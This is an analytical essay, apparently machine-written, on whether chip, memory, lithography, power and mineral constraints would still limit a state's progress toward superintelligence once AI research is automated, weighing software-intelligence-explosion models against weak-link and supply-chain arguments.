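# Whether resource constraints bind a state pursuing advanced AI once AI research is automated

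## What the question is and what AI development physically needs

Advanced AI requires ideas about how to build and train a system, and a very large amount of computing hardware to test those ideas and run the result. Until recently, people supplied nearly all the ideas. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that they are on track to automate most of the research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Analysts disagree about how much hardware would then limit progress. It might matter more than ever because it would be the only input still scarce, or better software might make up for the shortage. The answer matters to governments because hardware is much easier to withhold from a rival than ideas.

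The simplest case is a state that has automated its AI research but has no secure supply of chips. Its data centres are full of older chips, its own factories cannot make more of the same quality, and the foreign firms that can may stop selling at any time. Some analysts think this will matter little, because the state's AI researchers will keep finding ways to get more out of the chips it has, and a great power with the best AI will manage to build, buy or seize whatever else it needs. Others think the AI researchers will soon lack the computing power to test their ideas, and that building factories and winning over reluctant suppliers will remain slower than improving software.

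Automated AI research, in this dispute, is AI systems doing the work of designing, testing and improving AI systems with little or no human labour. Being able to automate is not quite the same as having done it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements on its own at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost, and they point out that people might keep the jobs anyway because of regulation or slow adoption. (By the measurements in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company behind ChatGPT had the equivalent of a research intern by September 2026, and it hopes for a full automated researcher by March 2028.)

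Superintelligence, a further step, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues answer that it may not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or because self-improvement may run short of a necessary input. The version of Good's idea that matters most for a state without chips is the software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. Forecasters do not treat very fast progress as certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that asked forecasting experts how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two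 years as it did from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at 18%, even assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

The word "constraint" needs more care than it usually gets. A binding constraint is a limit whose loosening would change the result. Take a state that makes its own AI chips, each of which needs one processor and one set of memory. Its plants can turn out a million processors a year but only 200,000 sets of memory, so its output is

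chips = min(1,000,000, 200,000) = 200,000.

A state can be short of processors by any ordinary standard and still gain nothing from having more, if memory limits its output. Suppose it has a million processors but only 200,000 sets of memory, and each finished chip needs one of each. A second processor plant would cost billions and add no output, while doubling the memory would double it. Raising the memory sixfold, to 1.2 million sets, would raise output only to a million chips, because processors would then be the limit.

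The chip industry has gone through a similar sequence, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power exists and who has it. From late 2024 to early 2025, the binding limit was advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Packaging capacity then grew, and memory became the binding limit, which Epoch AI expects it to remain through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and of this type of memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Advanced processors were also scarce, but these companies could get more by outbidding phone makers, whereas almost no other buyers were left to outbid for memory.

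Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually caps output, however much there is of the other. When it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The elasticity is close to zero for processors and memory, which combine in fixed proportions, unlike many other inputs. There is no settled figure for AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments, and much of the dispute over resource constraints depends on it.

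### The chain behind a trained model

AI training produces a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy but is expensive to produce and run. Producing and running it both take computing power, or compute, which analysts measure by the number and speed of the chips available or by the calculations those chips perform. Compute in turn requires memory, factory equipment, electricity, buildings and minerals.

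AI chips run by the thousand in data centres, the largest of which are American. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 estimate that the Chinese company Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and Epoch AI multiplies the chips' draw by 2.5 to account for cooling, networking and the rest of the building. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts.

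China's strongest resource is electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that China will have enough power by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. Much of that power would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time. But China would have to use Chinese hardware, and Huawei's flagship server system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing. The 280 gigawatts would therefore be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. Rhodium Group still concludes that power does not limit China's data centres, whereas energy supply and transmission are the main limits on data centre growth elsewhere. An extra power station would therefore help an American AI company much more than a Chinese one.

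American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 to Nvidia; Google, Amazon and AMD account for much of the rest. Huawei designs China's best-known alternative, the Ascend series. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

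The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Rhodium Group estimates that two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of the market and the American firm Micron holds the other 15%. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, aims to mass-produce an older grade in 2026 but has not yet shown that it can. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Rhodium Group calculates that, even on pessimistic assumptions, China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, but the number it can finish depends on how much memory it can get.

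Most of the designers do not make their own chips. They send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and also packages them. Engineers grade production processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning finer and denser circuits. According to Rhodium Group, TSMC's capacity at grades finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

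The hardest chipmaking machines to replace are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which weigh about 165 tons and print circuit features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. This is the clearest case of a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few producers that they can stop everyone downstream. Without these machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can go below 7 nanometres only by accepting many more defective chips. Chinese toolmakers have gained ground in other equipment, and one of them, Naura, makes nearly every other kind of chipmaking tool. Foreign firms still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for these tools in 2026.

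The positions reverse for refined minerals, at the far end of the chain. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials in Rhodium Group's survey. It produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the cores of fibre-optic cable, and AI data centres need large amounts of that cable. China also refines nearly all of the world's dysprosium and terbium, the two rare earths used in most high-strength magnets. Chipmaking tools contain such magnets. Fabrication plants also consume purified gases, including helium for cooling and neon for the lasers in older lithography machines.

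China is strong at the two ends of the chain, minerals and electricity, while the United States and its allies hold the middle. The United States depends heavily on those allies, since memory comes largely from South Korea, fabrication from Taiwan and lithography from the Netherlands. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes that only the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, and that other states, however much they spend, can only choose among forms of "managed dependency". Rhodium Group excludes the United States as well, and regards China as the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency on its own, though China has not reached it yet. For now, every state lacks at least one link, like the state in the opening example, and they differ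 in which link they lack and who holds it.

### What a state would spend its compute on

The final training runs that produce released AI models account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculated the share from company accounts and stock-market filings. At OpenAI in 2024 it was about 10%, some $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese firms, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was about 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. Final runs' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The sample is only three companies, but the pattern holds across two countries and a more than twentyfold difference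 in budget.

When sceptics about software say that research needs hardware, they mean experimental compute, the share of compute used to test research ideas. These experiments serve largely to raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues find that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A state that could sustain that progress on a frozen stock of chips would train steadily better models on them. It is unclear whether it could, because the compute available for experiments also grew very fast over those years.

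Automated AI researchers create a new demand for chips because they need chips to run on. As of mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself). The median researcher there used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Unlike human researchers, automated ones use the same stock of chips as their experiments, so a state with few chips has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as three separate inputs, any of which could become the bottleneck.

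Chips move between these uses fairly freely. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half to serve its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government in a hurry could order companies to switch the half that serves products to research. This would roughly double research compute once, but the companies would lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

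### Chips in hand and chips to come

If an embargo cuts a state off from its chip suppliers, the state loses the flow of new chips arriving each month but keeps the stock it has already installed. Some published figures measure the stock and others the flow, so the two are easy to confuse.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Chinese totals are the least certain of these figures. Chinese firms also rent computing power abroad, and the ownership figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip used as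 the standard unit) into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a national total of around 2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone uses 1.7 million.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the flow of new AI computing capacity had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year. The total stock of capacity has grown at a similar pace. It tripled in 2025, and the latest annual figure, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth.

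If a country with 10% of the world's compute received no more chips while the world total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to less than 4% after one year and about 1.5% after two. It would still have all its original chips, and if its researchers improved the software fast enough, it could do more with them each year. This is the whole basis for thinking that a state cut off from new chips might keep making progress. But it could not easily match a rival that had both better software and new chips.

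AI chips tend to become outdated before they wear out. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, after which newer designs do the same work for less money and power. A state with spare electricity and no alternative could use old chips for longer, but it would miss out on newer chips' greater suitability for running AI agents, which matters for automated research in particular. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when total compute grew 2.6-fold, largely because of this advantage.

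A state that sees an embargo coming can also stockpile what it will need. In December 2024, shortly before American export controls closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers. Huawei and other Chinese designers have since been drawing on such stockpiles, which are finite.

### Delay and ceiling

Most physical limits are delays that people can overcome with money and time, by building the plant or opening the mine. The lead time is the gap between the decision to build and the first output. It can be under two years for the largest data centres and about eight for a rare-earth mine outside China. A ceiling is a limit that waiting does not lift. China's lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography looks like a ceiling, as long as ASML does not sell it the machines and nobody in China learns to build them. Huawei's answer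 is to stack circuits vertically, which packs more into each chip without finer printing. Epoch AI does not expect the first chip of that kind before 2030. If the method works, the lack of these machines will have been a long delay for China rather than a ceiling.

Hardware delays matter more when AI progress is faster. If progress is gradual, waiting two years for a data centre is a minor setback. If automated research compresses years of progress into months, the contest may be decided before the data centre is finished, so the delay would be in practice a fixed limit on the state's hardware. Explosive software progress would therefore make additional hardware nearly irrelevant for a state that can start it on the chips it already has, but decisive for a state with slightly too few chips, because it would have no time to get more.

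Whether a shortage matters also depends on the state's goal. A state might want to reach superintelligence at all, by a certain date, or before a particular rival. The same shortage can be harmless to the first goal but prevent the last. People who disagree about whether resources matter sometimes have different goals in mind.

The answer depends first on whether automated researchers can make enough progress with the compute a state already has. If they cannot, it depends on how fast the state could build the missing parts of the supply chain at home, whether allies and trading partners would supply them in the meantime, and whether the state could take them by threat or force. It also depends on whether a rival could keep them from the state by denial, which covers export controls, embargo, blockade and sabotage, if the rival is short of something too.

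## The case that resources stop being the limit

Some of the people who have argued most fully that resources stop being the limit are alarmed by the prospect. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, of the London organisations ControlAI and Conjecture, work out what the great powers would do if no international agreement stopped them from building dangerous AI.

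They argue that if AI systems take over the key bottlenecks of AI research, the steps that now slow progress, then "the proficiency of an actor's strongest AI at AI R&D" will be the one factor driving every capability that matters strategically. The state with the best AI will improve its AI fastest, and it can use the improved system to develop weapons as well as to do further research. Its lead can therefore only grow, until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to overpower every other state. A rival that sees this coming has one last chance to attack the leader's AI programme. So the four expect the race to end with one superpower permanently dominant, with a major war, or with an AI that nobody controls.

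Finally, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold supplies that a superpower's AI programme needs. The four think this would only delay the programme, because superpowers are likely to develop domestic supply chains "in a handful of years".

The four accept that their conclusion depends on AI automating AI research. If AI progress levels off before that happens, they write, no single factor decides the outcome and the future becomes harder to predict. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such automation is, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that hosted the workshop.

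Their fullest reasoning about physical resources is in an earlier survey of expert opinion, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). It describes a "dominance doctrine", whose holders expect the first state with superintelligence to overpower the rest. On this view, research might well run short of compute or energy, but AI may remove those shortages too, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of better chips. The pace of research would then depend only on how good the best AI is at AI research. Amadori and colleagues are describing other people's view, but their own model centres on the same single factor.

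This reasoning has a gap. If memory chips are one of the key bottlenecks, a shortage of them can still limit progress after AI has automated the researchers' jobs. Closing the gap requires one of two further claims. The strong claim is that a state needs few new inputs, because its automated researchers can get a very long way on the chips it already has. The weaker claim is that the state does need more inputs, but a great power can get them. The four seem to make the strong claim when they talk of a single factor, but what they write about suppliers commits them only to the weaker one. The best arguments for the strong claim come from researchers who were not writing about rival states.

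### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson make the strong claim in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They think such an explosion is plausible but not certain. If it is possible, they write, "hardware constraints are irrelevant for AI becoming incredibly powerful very quickly".

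Training a leading AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run a great many copies as researchers. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Each copy might do much less work than a person. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this gap to shrink quickly because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

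That many extra researchers would speed up progress at first. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing down. If the later two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that second pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real software has some physical limit, so progress would slow down before then, but possibly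 not until the software had become enormously better.

The general condition comes from a standard equation in the economics of research. Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Leaving out constants, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is normally below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, L^λ · A^(−β).

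While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good gives twice as much research labour on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2, and each time software doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times better, it is growing twice as fast. If the two values are swapped, growth slows by the same factor at each doubling, and after ten it is half as fast. It would be hard to tell early on which path a state was on, because after three doublings growth would be only 23% faster in the first case and 19% slower in the second.

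Researchers can estimate r before AI has automated anything. If software is improving at a steady rate, the growth in research labour must be just offsetting the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research labour. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28% a year by roughly 7% annual growth in American programmers and computer science graduates. This gives an r of about 4, but they put little trust in that figure. They prefer Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem.

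These figures mostly measure how much less compute it takes to do the same thing. They leave out much of the gain from better fine-tuning and new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission might justify doubling r, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, while automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not.

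Most of that range lies above 1, but only because of the upward adjustments, which rest largely on judgement. Halving the image recognition figure without raising it first gives an r of 0.7. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", which seems to be about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

A state that has lost its chip supply might still improve its software a good deal, even if r is too low for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson consider the case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before, so the first five take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They liken that, very roughly, to a year of recent progress at the leading companies from all sources, including new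 chips. So an embargo that began on the day of full automation might have little effect for a year. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the embargo would hardly matter until software approached its limits.

Training time is another possible obstacle, since a new leading model can take months to train however clever its designers are. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. They also expect some improvements, such as better tools built around an existing model, to need no new training run. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

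### How much progress, and how soon

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year. They estimate a chance of about 20% that it would produce more than ten years of progress in one year. They count three years of progress as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

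They simulated what happens after an AI company fully automates its research, on the assumptions that its compute stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. Full automation, as they define it, replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They assumed that software progress would at once become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. (A survey of five AI researchers pointed to about 10, and a simple economic formula to 15, but they chose to be cautious.)

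For r they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. To get the median, they started from the same image recognition figure of 1.4 and raised it to about 4 to allow for new abilities and better post-training. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy improvements that appear with each increase in hardware scale, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation arrived.

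They also assumed that r declines steadily as software approaches a ceiling, and reaches zero there. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so with their median values progress accelerates for a while and then slows down. They place the ceiling at a training efficiency 6 to 16 powers of ten above that of the first fully automated researchers. Part of this gap comes from their assumption that training the first such AI takes 10^28 calculations, whereas a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 while learning over a lifetime. The rest is their guess at how far better data and learning methods could surpass the brain. Nobody has observed gains on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, which is less than three powers of ten.

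Davidson and Houlden make an assumption that especially favours a state short of chips. They set the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute at 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute, though the labour needed keeps rising as compute gets scarcer. If the true figure is well below 1, a lack of compute for experiments would hold progress back however many researchers there were.

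The feedback loop contributes little to the two headline probabilities. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years of software progress, or an average speed-up of six. They spread the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, and about 60% of that range lies above six. Ten years of progress requires an average speed-up of twenty, and about 17% of the range lies above that. The published probabilities are therefore close to what they would be if progress sped up on the day of automation and then stayed at a constant pace.

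Acceleration matters much more over shorter periods. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of three years' progress within four months at about 40%. That requires software progress 18 times as fast as before, and only about a fifth of the range they assumed for the initial speed-up is that high. They put the chance of ten years' progress within four months at about 10%, which requires software progress 60 times as fast as before, well above that range.

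A state short of chips might not get the same initial jump. The simulation holds compute constant at the level of a leading AI company, which is enough to run 900 times the company's former research labour. With fewer chips, a state could run fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments. Davidson and Houlden's equation, with their median values, implies that the pace of progress is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power of 0.6. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips, divided between researchers and experiments in the same way, would therefore advance at about a quarter of its rival's speed if both started with the same software.

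A state with fewer chips would still accelerate if r were above 1, because r in the equation does not depend on the number of chips. The strong claim therefore works best for a state that only wants to reach superintelligence eventually. If the state has to get there before a rival with ten times the hardware, the equation gives little reason to think it would succeed.

### What a lead would be worth

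The argument in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* requires a leader's advantage to grow, and the same equation shows when it would. If two states have equal chips and neither can copy the other, a state that starts three months behind follows the same path as the leader and stays three months behind.

A three-month lead may become a larger advantage as progress accelerates. If software doubles every three months, which is Davidson and Houlden's figure for recent years, the leader's software is twice as good as its rival's. If progress accelerates until software doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the leader's software becomes a smaller multiple of its rival's over time. So the leader's relative advantage grows only if the research loop is explosive, which having the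 best AI does not guarantee.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an early account of what such a lead might mean for geopolitics. He argued that superintelligence would compress a century of military technological progress into less than a decade. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own, using technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he thought a few months might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human-level to far better in that time.

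He also saw that a rival could steal such a lead. He estimated that better American algorithms might soon be as useful as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he considered security at American laboratories so poor that China could steal them. If Chinese spies copied a finished automated researcher, China could start an intelligence explosion of its own. Stolen software would help a state with few chips by making its existing hardware more useful. The leader's advantage could therefore shrink as well as grow, and the more the race depends on software, the more of that advantage a thief could copy.

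### The weaker claim

Aschenbrenner expected the AI race to require clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually a trillion, and he argued that China could build them. He thought the binding constraint would be "industrial mobilization" rather than chips, above all supplying the 100 gigawatts of electricity that a trillion-dollar cluster would need. China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States had. He also argued that China's existing 7-nanometre chip process was good enough. Huawei's chips were two to three times worse than Nvidia's per dollar, but a determined government could pay the difference, and he saw a reasonable chance that China would make these chips at large scale within a few years.

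So far he looks right about electricity, since China has plenty, and too optimistic about chips, since a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many Huawei can finish. His "few years" are not over. Even so, the example shows how the weaker claim can go wrong, because a state can get enough of the input everyone was watching and then find that it lacks another.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a position close to the weaker claim. They urge nations to secure domestic supply chains for AI chips, which makes sense if chips will keep mattering and a state can get them with enough effort.

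*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that suppliers can only delay a superpower by a handful of years. That would be quick for building a chip industry, but it is a long time in the race the paper describes, where the leader pulls further ahead every month. If the Netherlands and South Korea cut off one superpower for three years and kept supplying the other, the first would probably lose by the paper's own reasoning, even if its factories opened on schedule. The limit on what suppliers can do is reassuring if both superpowers face the same delay, or if the one that is cut off has finished building before research is automated.

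The follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, gives timing more weight. It proposes a coalition of states that would restrict exports of AI hardware and, if necessary, isolate an offending superpower economically. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. According to the paper, diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if it came early. But it argues that a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and that even complete economic isolation might not stop it.

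That last argument is about determination. A government may be willing to suffer almost anything for superintelligence and still have no lithography machines. For isolation to fail, the state must also have found another source for the missing imports or no longer need them.

The strong and weaker claims therefore make a better case together than either does alone. A state under embargo could use its installed chips to improve its software for a year or two, then use the resulting AI to design better chips, plan factories and perhaps direct robots to build them. It would need enough hardware to begin, and its AI would help it get the rest. Holders of the dominance doctrine suggest something like this when they say that AI itself may relieve shortages of compute and energy. But the plan could fail in two ways. If r is below 1 on the chips the state has, progress may slow before its AI is good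 enough to help. If r is above 1 but better AI can't speed up factory construction much, the state will have excellent chip designs but will still have to wait for the factories to make them.

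## The case that resources still limit a state

Even if an AI could design a chip plant in an afternoon, somebody would still have to build it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that bringing a new plant into use takes four years. One year is spent designing the building, planning the production process and working out why the first chips failed, and the other three go to construction and testing. If an AI did all of that thinking instantly, the project would still take three years, only a quarter less. Most of that gain doesn't require superintelligence. Thinking ten times as fast as people do would cut the project to 3.1 years, and infinite speed would save only about five more weeks.

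A process that needs every one of its steps can go only as fast as the slowest ones, which economists call weak links. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to superintelligence in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They imagined an AI that becomes infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks but cannot much improve the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, total output stays finite, because it depends on whatever is "essential but hard to improve". They point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations, limited by the laws of thermodynamics, have become only modestly more efficient.

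Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that goes on the tasks at which machines become infinitely productive, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinite productivity in a quarter of the economy raises output by a third, the same result as for the chip plant. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 18%. These figures depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, infinitely productive cognitive labour would more than triple output, and at 1 it would make output infinite.

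The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that only people can do, rather than missing machines or minerals. The same reasoning can be applied to a state that lacks lithography equipment, but the model's numbers can't. The weak links may also be temporary. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth explodes by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

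In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) answer the weak-link argument mainly by arguing that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. They therefore think bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, provided that automation spreads through the economy fast enough. But both replies concern automation of all or much of the economy, and the state in this dispute has automated only its AI research. It still needs people or robots to pour concrete and dig mines. Nor will AI create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out.

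A better reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI might speed up the physical work too. Aghion and colleagues modeled this case with an equation in which productivity at physical tasks rises with the AI's intelligence, so an explosion in intelligence produces an explosion in physical productivity. In a footnote, they gave the alternative assumption that physical productivity has a fixed maximum. The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions, and neither can be tested yet because no superintelligence exists. In the chip plant example, an AI that also halved the time for construction and testing would open the plant in eighteen months. To open it in four months, the AI would have to make construction and testing nine times as fast.

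### Experiments that take their own time

Experiments would still slow research after it is automated. Keeping chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, argues that a developer with AI researchers could probably add that many within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But each AI researcher would still have to run experiments, often larger than the last, and wait for the results. The wait is hardest to shorten when an experiment involves the physical world. According to the report, improvements in chip manufacturing therefore "cannot be sped up arbitrarily" and will dampen self-improvement.

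Slow experiments are a more serious obstacle to building a chip industry than to improving software on chips the state already has. Testing a new training method takes computing time, while testing a new way of printing circuits requires somebody to make the circuits and see which ones work.

It might seem that a large enough research force could run all the experiments at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why it could not. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not have doubled its productivity ten minutes later, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. Better tools can loosen this limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let the engineers test many changes side by side. (A state short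 of chips might struggle to run it.)

Trammell's model has three possible outcomes. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the research force grows, an explosion can proceed as usual. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not treat this as a hard physical limit, and he says researchers have barely studied which outcome is likely.

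The length of a development cycle matters for a similar reason. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number that works much like r in the previous section. When it is above 1, a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation of AI, but the larger gain arrives only when that generation does. If the number is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the gain takes about ten months to double, however many researchers the state has. If a generation takes a week, the gain doubles in twelve days. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that, however fast the improvements grow, progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycle keeps shrinking towards zero.

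A state does not need infinite progress, and a fixed cycle of a few weeks would still allow a great deal of progress in a year. This result would matter much more if each cycle had to include a physical step, such as waiting for a new batch of chips.

### When software needs more hardware than there is

Burtsev also models a case in which researchers know how to build a more capable AI but lack the hardware to run it. If an AI of a given capability needs more compute than the available chips, power and buildings can support, it cannot run until more are built.

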